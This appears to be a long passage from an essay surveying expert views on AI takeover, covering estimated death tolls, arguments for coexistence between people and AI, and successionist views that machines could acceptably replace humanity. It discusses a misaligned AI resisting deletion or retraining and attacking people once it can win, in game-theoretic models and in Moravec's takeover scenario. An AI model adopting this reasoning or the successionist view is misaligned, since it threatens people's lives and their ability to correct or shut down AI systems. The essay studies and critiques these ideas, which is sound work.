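The total depends heavily on the first line. A commenter on Redwood Research's site shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He attributed about 1 percentage point to preferences left by training, 1 to trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5 to 10 to aliens. He thought that if developers made an AI that kept caring about people once it became superintelligent, there would probably be no takeover.

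The table below changes only the 85 per cent and keeps Greenblatt's other figures in proportion.

| Chance of at least slight concern | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 23% | 51% |
| 60% | 34% | 61% |
| 15% (the commenter's upper limit) | 54% | 80% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. It keeps Greenblatt's ratio, in which an expansion that kills a large share of people kills everyone only 60 per cent of the time. But Greenblatt says that AIs with no motive to spare anyone would leave no survivors. If every such expansion ended in extinction, the 54 per cent would rise to about 84 per cent, close to MIRI's view.

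The middle row may be closer to what Greenblatt's later comments imply. He put the chance that AIs intrinsically care enough to keep people alive at 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade provides a motive at 75 per cent, but only if the AIs take acausal trade seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent and those conditions always held, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 per cent. If the conditions held only half the time, it would fall to 59 per cent. The motives are not fully independent, as Greenblatt accepts, because both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds.

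His overall estimates have also changed. In 2023 he gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-in-three chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33 per cent likely. He later lowered the first figure to 20 per cent. After publishing his 2025 notes, he raised the chance that expansion kills most people from 25 to 35 per cent, and the chance that it leads to something like extinction from 15 to 25 per cent. If the other parts of his estimate stayed the same, the chance of extinction would again be about a third. These figures are guesses, and none of the changes followed from an experiment.

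### Whether the difference matters

Greenblatt does not think anyone should act very differently because of these numbers. If people would lose control of the future in either case, they should try about as hard to prevent a takeover that kills 25 per cent of them as one that kills 90 per cent. Christiano says much the same about a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of billions of deaths. Suppose the chance of a takeover were 20 per cent (an invented figure). An enormous effort to prevent it would be justified whether the expected deaths were about 800 million, as Greenblatt's estimate would imply, or about 1.4 billion, as a 90 per cent death rate would imply.

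Christiano still objects to the claim that everyone would die, because he thinks it is false. He says a 50 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills everyone is practically as alarming as 95 per cent, so people who insist on near-certainty gain little and make themselves look unreasonable. Another critic objects on moral grounds, arguing that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who owns distant galaxies. If Soares cares mainly about the galaxies, the critic says, he should be especially careful not to frighten people with a prediction of death he has not examined closely. The critic compares doing so to climate activists saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

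Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He argued that if machines destroyed people's bodies and kept copies of their brains, most people he meets would say they had died, even if the copies were later run in an alien zoo. He partly accepted that leaving out such possibilities could mislead, and he considered adding footnotes about them. His argument answers the complaint about uploads, but not the possibility that people survive in their own bodies, which Christiano expects even from an AI that devotes only a billionth of its resources to kindness.

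Estimates of how many people would survive a takeover affect some decisions. Greenblatt mentions that measures that could not ultimately stop a takeover might still reduce the number of people who die in failed attempts before it. On his figures, such measures could save a great many lives, though they would be pointless if everyone were going to die soon afterwards.

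## The view that people and superintelligence could live together

Coexistence means that people and superintelligent AI both last, and that people keep a life worth living. An AI that cared about people only slightly might fall short of this by keeping them alive in shelters while it took everything else. People who think coexistence is possible give different reasons. Some think machines will need people, and some think machines will benefit from trading with them. Others think the law could make peace more beneficial than war, or that developers could give machines a strong concern for people. These reasons differ in how well they would hold up as AI grew stronger, and in how much control people would keep.

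### Machines that need people

Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that AI depends too heavily on people for a superintelligence to want them extinct. They listed three ways in which one species has driven another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its climate or habitat. They thought none of these applied to AI as it stood, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence, they argued, would presumably recognise this and protect people, who would be as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to human life. They therefore considered mutualism, in which two species benefit each other, far more likely than competition.

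They also denied that the more intelligent species naturally wipes out the less intelligent one. In the Late Devonian, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. The example supports their point about intelligence, but the plants killed other species as a side effect of growing, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect an indifferent AI to kill people.

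Richards and colleagues say a superintelligence would stop depending on people if machines ran all the mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data-centre construction. It might then decide that people were a drain on resources and kill them. They expect full automation to take a long time, since robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. Critch expects companies to take the same steps, one industry at a time. He disagrees with Richards and colleagues mainly about whether people would use those chances.

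An AI that depends on people also has a reason to end that dependence. A company that relies on a single supplier looks for a second one, and an AI would have a stronger reason to look for an alternative if people could switch it off. An AI could need people and still treat them badly, as slave owners did with their slaves. It might need several million miners and technicians and have no use for anyone else.

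The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) makes a more cheerful version of the argument in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*. He imagines a fairly dim AI working out that it could trick people into building power stations, making chips and digging up rare earths for it, then points out that people already do all this voluntarily. He also thinks AI would rather be elsewhere, because it does best in a cold vacuum and has trouble with water. In his view, Earth offers it almost nothing except people and the materials they extract.

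Stock does not believe in doomsday scenarios, but he describes how one could happen. The AI would wait a century while people trained robots to do everything humans now do and came to rely on machines for food, housing and transport. Then it would stop working, by which time the machines would no longer need people. His point about space supports coexistence only if the AI leaves before it has used up the Earth, where it would build its first factories.

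James Lovelock, who proposed that living things jointly regulate conditions on Earth, thought people and superintelligent machines could live together because both would need a cool planet. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted electronic beings that would think about ten thousand times as fast as people and see people roughly as people see plants. The Sun is slowly brightening, and Lovelock believed that forests, plankton and soil help keep the Earth from overheating. He therefore expected the machines to have a selfish reason to look after living things.

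If Lovelock is right, the machines would need plants and microbes much more than they would need people. That need might be temporary, because the Sun brightens by only about 1 per cent in a hundred million years and machines could put up a sunshade long before that became a problem. Lovelock himself thought organic life would probably die out eventually, and he did not expect the machines to mourn people.

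In the version in Noema, people would keep real power for as long as the machines depended on them, because they could refuse to build or repair the machines. In Stock's version, people would keep much less power, because they would not know whom they were serving. In Lovelock's, they would be well cared for but have almost no influence.

### Trade between unequal partners

People might still have something to offer after machines had surpassed them at everything. The usual argument for this is the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing every good. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* works through an example in which two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

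| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours alone | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make 10 hotdogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hotdogs it wanted. Compared with making everything itself, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

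Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it protects the weaker party. It compares trading with not trading, and in both cases Sylvania still exists and owns its land. Freedonia has a third option, which is to take the land. Let *G* be what Freedonia gains from trade, *L* what it would gain from Sylvania's land, and *C* what it would lose by conquering it. Freedonia does better by trading only if

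*G* > *L* − *C*

The theorem guarantees that trade can make *G* positive, but it doesn't determine *L* or *C*. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the land would save Freedonia four hours even after the effort of conquest, four times as much as trade saves it. Sylvania could still keep the peace by adding five hotdogs to each shipment, which would save Freedonia another three hours. But those hotdogs take Sylvania five hours to make, so it would be working 50 hours again and would gain nothing from trade. If the land were worth much more, Sylvania could not make enough hotdogs to match its value and still feed itself.

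Yudkowsky argues that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land. The same comparison looks bad for people living beside a superintelligence. The world has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and solar panels on that area would generate nearly 80 kilowatts on average, enough to run several dozen of today's AI chips. An AI that wanted the land for power would do better to keep a person only if that person's work was worth more to it than the work of all those chips. The person's work could be worth less than that if the AI grew food more efficiently or put its panels somewhere else.

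In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) think that trade between people and AI could last much longer than most people expect, depending on which resource the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task, including maintaining its own computers. If it is short of chips, using them to steer a repair robot leaves fewer for finding primes. It would rather hire people to do the repairs, since people don't run on chips, and pay them with something it can spare, such as a vaccine formula. People could become very rich in this economy.

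If the AI is short of energy, the arrangement collapses, because people need energy too and use it less efficiently. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A shortage of chips also seems less likely to last than a shortage of energy. Machines that could build chip factories would eventually make all the chips they could power, and energy, land and raw materials would then limit them. Comparative advantage could therefore help people less as AI built up its industry and grew stronger.

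Trade by itself gives people no control over AI. People keep what they own and can turn down a bad offer, as long as something stops the AI from taking their property without paying.

### Giving machines legal rights

Salib, a lawyer, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to use the law to prevent conflict between people and AI. Their model mainly covers AI of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side, rather than superintelligence. The AI is misaligned and can plan around what people will do. It might escape human control, but it would run a serious risk of losing a fight.

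Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent, it is worth less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. Because police and governments would help the owner, it also has a reason to disable anyone who might help. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between "AIs" and "humans". The first number in each cell is what the AIs get, and the second is what humans get.

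| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Shutting the AI down can count as an attack by humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could each have had 3,000 by holding back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. This result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their size, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different order would produce a different game.

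Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect to be deleted. A law against deleting them might help, but only within narrow limits. Suppose the law made humans treat obedient AIs better, so that the payoffs from exploitation were 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans, instead of 0 and 5,000. The AIs would then rather obey than fight, and humans would rather exploit them than leave them alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could work. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement, and 3,999 is not enough for both. Humans would also always be tempted to repeal a law that took value from them.

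The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if either broke it, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many small contracts that a court could enforce, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all further trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, so both do better by trading.

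For this to work, AIs would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them, all of which corporations already have. Without property rights, an AI could lose its earnings as soon as it received them. Salib and Goldstein advise against giving AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their workings private, since any of these could quickly upset the balance of power.

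The example is more fragile than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before, trade that goes on forever is worth

3 / *d*

and this exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. The chance that trade will break down has the same effect as a discount. If the two sides made one deal a day, they could tolerate a chance of breakdown of about 20 per cent a year. With one deal a year, they could tolerate only 0.06 per cent. Gains that grew from one deal to the next would relax the limit.

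Contracts make peace possible but do not guarantee it, because peace also requires trust. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to trade. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

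Salib and Goldstein offer some evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These effects are real, but they occurred among people of similar strength who could not easily do without each other. They are also averages, and trade does not always prevent war. Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

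### Why a bargain might fail

Goldstein (2025) examines how peace between people and AI could break down in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He uses a standard theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining. Because war is destructive, some agreement should leave both sides better off than fighting, and the question is why they sometimes fail to reach it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the theory. People and an AI are dividing resources worth 100. The AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning everything in a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 50 to the AI and 30 to people, so both prefer any agreement that gives the AI between 50 and 70.

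People and the AI could still fight if they disagreed about who was stronger. If people put the AI's chance of winning at 30 per cent, they would expect 60 from war, so they would offer the AI no more than 40, which it would refuse. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure, its inner workings are hard to interpret, and it may analyse the same information differently from people.

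People and the AI could also fight because one side was getting stronger. Suppose both know that next year the AI's chance of winning will be 95 per cent. It could then insist on at least 85, leaving people with 15 at most. People could expect 30 from fighting now, so they would do better to fight. The AI might promise to stick to this year's terms, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. Goldstein expects rapid jumps in AI capability to cause this kind of problem. He suggests measuring AI's abilities better, capping their growth, making AI systems more like people and letting them take part in democratic politics. A cap that held would reduce the danger by preventing superintelligence rather than by making it safe to live with.

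Bargaining depends on each side being able to hurt the other. A commenter on the paper's introduction on LessWrong objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid, and that AI doom might be more like one of those disasters than a war between rivals. The commenter added that working out how ants could negotiate with humans would solve only a small part of the ants' problem.

Salib and Goldstein largely accept this for what they call high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. Such an AI would not have to fear the payoffs of 0 and 1,000 in the table, and it would gain nothing from deals with people if their work were worth nothing to it. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a superintelligence might gain from such deals if comparative advantage kept people useful. Their case for lasting peace with superintelligence therefore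 depends on the same shortage of chips.

The prospect of such an AI could also undermine the peace beforehand. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation is stable in their model only if nobody knows in advance when trade will end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last before the AI had no more use for people, the AI would attack at that point. People would see this coming and attack one deal earlier, so the AI would want to attack earlier still, and so on back to the first deal. In reality nobody could know the date, which helps keep the peace, but each side might still see the end approaching and attack first.

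People would keep more control under this proposal than under most others, at least at first. They would still write the laws, run the courts and choose the government. But companies would lose the power to delete or retrain an AI at will, which most people now consider the final safeguard. The AI would also accumulate property, which would give it influence.

### A mother's concern

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would care about people regardless of what they could do for it. He argued that trying to keep a much more intelligent system submissive would fail because it would find ways round any restriction. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby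 controlling its mother, which it can do only because she cares about it.

If this worked, it would be a more durable basis for coexistence than need, trade or law. A mother does not stop caring for a child who has no useful skills, so an AI's care for people would not weaken as they fell further behind it in ability. The tendency of agents to protect their goals, which Bostrom describes as a danger, would become an advantage. Few mothers would take a pill that made them indifferent to their children, and an AI that cared about people in the same way would resist losing that care.

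Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this technically. Evolution produced maternal care over many millions of years, in animals whose genes survived only if their young did, and nothing in AI training resembles that. He also asks for far more than the slight concern that Christiano and Greenblatt think an AI might pick up by accident. Developers would have to create maternal care on purpose, and Hinton's proposal does not make that easier.

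Mothers also care mostly about their own children, so it would matter whether the AI cared about everyone or mainly about the people who built it. Good parents raise children to run their own lives. An AI that treated adults as permanent infants would keep them safe and well fed, but it would make all the important decisions. Hinton's word "control" overstates the influence a baby has, because a baby can get its mother out of bed but can't choose where the family lives.

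Hinton is not certain that the idea will work. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him telling the Digital World Conference in Geneva, "We don't know whether we can coexist with superintelligent AI", and adding that people were building it anyway. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and that nobody knew how to estimate it.

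### Merger and "Plan B"

In *Wisdom at the Brink*, a draft chapter, the historian Michael Bess (2018) considers a "Plan B" in case people fail to prevent superintelligence. His first choice is for humanity not to build such machines until somebody can show that they are stable and obedient. He thinks people would be completely at the mercy of a machine that improved itself explosively, so Plan B applies only if progress is gradual and the machines stay obedient. He says he has no idea how designers would achieve this.

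Bess describes two possible outcomes. In one, a well-meaning group gets superintelligent machines first and uses them to hold a monopoly on military force. Poverty almost disappears, and people can criticize their rulers freely but cannot vote them out. Bess thinks this is possible because powerful people have sometimes declined to dominate others. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to build a world empire, and Mikhail Gorbachev let Eastern Europe leave Soviet control. But a monopoly on superintelligence would have to stay with well-meaning people indefinitely, and the American monopoly lasted only four years.

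In the other version, the United Nations holds the machines in trust for everybody. National delegations debate the machines' suggestions and almost always agree to them because they make sense. The delegates have full legal control, but the machines propose nearly every law and policy. By Sienicki and Sienicki's test, this is permanent disempowerment only if people could no longer change course. Bess's delegates still have the votes and institutions to change course, but they could not easily give up the machines, because only the machines can detect rogue teams secretly building an uncontrolled superintelligence.

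In Bess's imagined future, people also partly merge with machines. They can have brain implants that connect them directly to the internet and wear caps that let them share memories, and his narrator wonders whether they are turning into machines. Some people see merging as a route to coexistence, since humans who were part of the superintelligence would have no separate rival to fear. But merging would help only if the human part remained useful. A brain cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip performs billions of operations a second, so a system that had to wait for a brain would probably lose to one that did not. People could keep up by replacing more of the brain, but eventually little of the original person might remain.

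How much control a merged person kept would depend on who controlled the implant. In a separate discussion of how a malevolent group might use such a monopoly, Bess imagines a police state that implants monitoring devices, and possibly mind-altering ones, in people's brains. He doubts that anyone could ever bring down such a state.

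## The view that machine successors would be no loss

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for suitable machine minds to replace humanity. Successionists often agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that machines will end up running the world, but they don't think this would be a disaster.

### Mind children and worthy successors

Moravec wrote that machines would sweep the human race away, but he did not think of this as extinction. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for Wired, quotes him saying that robots "will be a continuation of us" and would no more end humanity than a new generation of children does. Moravec expected people to enjoy a long retirement first, paid for by taxes on robot-run companies. In his scenario, one of these companies goes bankrupt and leaves a research division in space with nobody in charge. Its machines compete, evolve and eventually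 want the Earth. He thought the takeover would be "swift and painless", and that the machines would later recreate people in simulations out of curiosity about their own origins.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), is among the best-known successionists. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) said people could view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and should then embrace it with pride. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can choose whether to celebrate AIs as their offspring or be horrified by them. He accepted that some possible outcomes are bad.

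Daniel Faggella, host of the podcast The Trajectory, has recorded a series of interviews on what should come after humanity. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode with Sutton, he describes the aim as working out how to define and create "a worthy successor". The word "worthy" matters because someone can hope for a machine successor and still fear most of the machines companies are likely to build.

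Elon Musk attributed a blunter version of this view to Google co-founder Larry Page when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, given to explain why he had helped to found OpenAI. He lost the case in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, so the verdict is not evidence about what Page said.

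The most detailed proposal is by Yamakawa and Matsuo, in *Life revolution scenario*. They want humanity to give up its position as the Earth's "technological ruler" and entrust the future to a society of digital life forms.

Successionists rely on three arguments, about the value of minds, the course of evolution and the fragility of biology. Even if these arguments are sound, each would need a further premise to justify killing anyone.

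### Minds made of silicon

The argument about minds starts from the premise that a being matters morally because of its mental life, such as what it can feel and understand, whatever its brain is made of. It adds that a machine could have a mental life as rich as a person's, so a world of such machines could be worth as much as a world of people. Page's alleged insult comes from animal ethics, where speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay on superintelligence as humanity's purpose, similarly argues that there is no reason to expect machines to make worse moral judgements than people, since "carbon is not a magical substrate".

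Moravec had an argument for the second premise when he was still at school. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with an artificial part that does exactly the same job, then replaces the others one by one until your whole brain is artificial. You behave as before throughout. Moravec asked at what point your humanness would have disappeared. It is hard to name one, though small changes can add up to a large one even when no single step seems to matter. The thought experiment also supports the premise only for machines that closely copy the workings of a human brain, which current AI systems do not.

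If the argument is sound, people would owe such machines roughly what they owe each other. Sutton accepts this and, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, argues that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Surprisingly, Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

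Even if machines matter as much as people, that does not give them permission to kill people. A baby matters as much as its grandparents, but it has no right to take their lives. People who object to speciesism against animals mostly want less killing.

A successionist who argues from equal worth to replacement must also assume that minds are interchangeable, so that destroying one is acceptable if a better one takes its place. Some utilitarians come close to this view because they judge an outcome by its total well-being. If a machine mind ran on 100 watts, as a human body does, the sunlight that Earth absorbs could power 150,000 times as many minds as there are people. Someone who simply added up well-being would want machines to have all of that sunlight, and would replace even the last living human if her 100 watts could run a slightly happier machine.

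Neither Moravec nor Sutton argues for this reasoning, and most people reject it when both minds are human. They do not think, for example, that a doctor may kill a patient to make room for a happier one.

### The next stage of evolution

Moravec and Sutton rely more on the idea that succession is the normal course of events. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) looked forward to culture escaping its "limiting Darwinian roots". Sutton sees the universe as having progressed from dust to stars, then to planets with life, and now to designed beings. He regards design as an advance because parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers understand what they make. His account of design does not describe today's AI models very well, since developers train them without fully understanding the result.

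He gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable.

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps but was still uneasy. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that this kinship would not make anyone comfortable handing them power. He added that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks planned. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over the world, that humanity's record is fairly poor, and that people should not feel entitled to a good future because they "are here first".

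The four steps are a forecast, like Hendrycks's prediction about natural selection among AIs, and an inevitable event can still be bad. Everyone dies eventually, but this doesn't make murder acceptable or medicine pointless. Sutton's conclusion is also much weaker than a prediction of extinction. He says power will pass to AI "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", and people who lose power may go on living.

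*The Silicon Man* tries to derive value from evolution by appealing to purpose. It argues that a finch's curved beak has the purpose of cracking nuts, although nobody designed it, and that humanity's purpose might, in the same sense, be to build superintelligence. The comparison fails as biology. Natural selection favoured the beak because it cracked nuts, but computers did not exist when human intelligence evolved, so they cannot be why selection favoured it.

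The essay itself raises a further difficulty, using an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food. This would explain why humans exist, but hardly anyone would think it gave them a reason to be eaten. Arena therefore adds that the superintelligence must be good in itself, which makes the argument from evolution depend on the argument about minds. Arena also concedes that digital minds might lack some essential moral sense.

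If Sutton is right that machines will inevitably succeed humans, people have good reason to care what their successors will be like and to prepare for losing power, but no reason to hurry the succession, since it would happen anyway.

### Machines that last longer

Moravec also thought that biology could not last. He told Platt that an ice age, an incurable disease, an unstable Sun or a large comet would sooner or later defeat humanity in its present form. In *After Life*, he added that protein is a poor material for living away from the Earth, because radiation damages it easily and it is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure.

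Yamakawa and Matsuo worry more about what people will do to themselves. They argue that technology has made weapons so powerful that a war between the Earth's rulers could destroy the biosphere. They think only the most intelligent beings could govern such technology safely, and that human brains improve slowly because children resemble their parents. Living things also multiply exponentially, which leads groups of similar individuals to fight over resources. Digital beings could design offspring quite unlike themselves, share their designs widely, and switch individuals on only when there was work for them. They expect a society of such beings to waste and fight less.

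They assume that all life has one ultimate goal, the "survival of information". They admit that this does not strictly follow from their account of life, but adopt it because they see no other promising candidate. This assumption is a weak basis for giving up control of the planet. A machine that stored every human genome and novel, and occasionally consulted them to design better factories, would meet the goal even if everyone had died.

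Even if lasting a long time were all that mattered, it would not require people to disappear. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that humanity has a chance *a* of 1 in 10,000 of dying out in any year, and that machines have a chance *b* of 1 in a million. Machines alone would last a million years on average. If both exist and the risks are independent, the average time until both are gone is

1/*a* + 1/*b* − 1/(*a* + *b*) ≈ 1,000,099 years

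People add only a century, but they take nothing away unless they endanger the machines. If human wars doubled the machines' yearly risk for as long as people were around, for example, removing people would make the machines safer. This is close to what Yamakawa and Matsuo fear, but it supports disarming people rather than killing them. Yamakawa and Matsuo present the handover as the better way to preserve humanity's information and activities.

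### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which people disappear, from being extinct, the condition that follows. This distinction helps to show how much successors could make up for. The two can be judged separately, just as someone may fear dying but not being dead. A superintelligence might kill everyone within a week, or it might persuade everyone, honestly and without pressure, to have no children, so that humanity died out over about 120 years. People would be equally extinct either way, but the first process would be horrific and the second perhaps harmless.

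Let *D* be the harm done by the process of human extinction, and *L* whatever the world loses because there are no more people. Torres describes three positions.

- Equivalence views count only *D*. If nobody suffers or dies early, extinction is not bad. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications.
- Further-loss views count *D* + *L*, so extinction can be a tragedy even if everyone chooses it.
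- Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing, for instance because human suffering would stop. Most people who hold them still think it would be very wrong to bring extinction about by killing.

Machine successors can reduce only *L*, the loss of the future humanity would have had. A valuable machine civilisation might replace that future, but it would do nothing for the people it had killed. For anyone who counts only *D*, the harm to those people, the killing is just as bad whatever the machines do afterwards. Successionism can therefore persuade only those who think that most of the badness of extinction lies in the lost future. Many longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, hold this view.

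*D* would be enormous. More than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. If they saw it coming, they would also lose the comfort of knowing that their families and the things they cared about would outlast them. Moravec's painless takeover would spare them fear and pain, but it would still cut their lives short. His comparison of the machines to children obscures this, because children do not usually take their parents' place by killing them.

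People would also have to agree to the change. Sutton told Patel that it should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. Taken literally, this rules out every AI takeover and most of Critch's slow route to extinction, since people who starve because machines have bought the farmland have not agreed to it. Moravec thought the free market would ensure consent, because everyone could decide whether to buy a robot. But someone who buys a robot to clean the house has not agreed to human extinction, either for themselves or for anyone else. When Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

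In a talk called *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell mentioned that some people want to get rid of humans altogether, said he disagreed, and offered to take a vote. He would surely win, but even if he lost, the majority could not consent to death on behalf of everyone else.

Some losses would also remain however happy the successors were. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. People value particular things, such as their friendships, songs, jokes and family celebrations, as well as happiness in general. Machines might have pleasures just as great, but that would do little to console people for losing these things, just as a more gifted child would not console parents who had lost their own.

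*The Silicon Man* answers that superintelligence would carry much of humanity with it, because developers train AI on nearly everything people have written. This is a fair reply for science and literature, since machines could complete a theory of physics and remember the dead. It is much less convincing for dancing or a family dinner, because a description cannot replace being there.

### If the machines feel nothing

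The successionist argument depends on the successors being conscious, at least if the value of the future lies in what somebody experiences. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is for a person in pain and presumably is not for a thermostat. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an extremely wealthy and technologically advanced society in which no one is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Competition could produce such a society if unconscious systems did the same work more efficiently than conscious ones. *L* would then be as large as if the machines had never existed.

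Moravec expected the first signs of awareness in robots to develop into consciousness like that of humans. When Platt pressed him, he argued that a robot that understood people could act as if it were conscious and claim that it was, and nobody could prove otherwise. This is a rather weak reason for confidence, because nobody could prove that the robot was conscious either. Language models make it weaker still, since they would probably imitate human descriptions of feelings whether or not they felt anything.

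Some philosophers think consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, so a suitable machine could have it. Others think it depends on something particular to living brains, so even a very intelligent machine might have none. The neuron thought experiment supports the first view but does not settle the question, because the patient would go on claiming to be conscious whichever view is correct.

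This uncertainty is a strong argument for keeping people alive. If the machines are conscious, a future shared with people would contain almost everything good about a future of machines alone, since people need so little of the Sun's energy. If the machines feel nothing, people and animals would be the only beings left whose lives could go well. Only a successionist who judges a future by its total number of minds would still have a reason to risk replacing people, because even at a 10 per cent chance of consciousness, the machines running on the Earth's sunlight would amount to an expected 15,000 minds for every person alive today.

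### A different worst case

Some writers define humanity so broadly that machines could belong to it. Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours as human, even if they are not biological. On these definitions, AI could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction, so people who agree that humanity must survive may still disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* must.

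The table compares how bad four outcomes would be on three views. The successionist in the last column cares about the deaths as well as the future.

| Outcome | Counting only harm to people | Counting the loss of a human future too | Successionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone; conscious machines flourish | Terrible | Terrible, and the future is lost | Terrible, but the future is saved |
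| AI kills everyone; the machines feel nothing | Equally terrible | Equally terrible | Worst of the four |
| People choose to have no children; conscious machines flourish | Not bad | The future is lost | Little or no loss |
| People survive and never build conscious machines | Not bad | No loss | Much of the possible future is lost |

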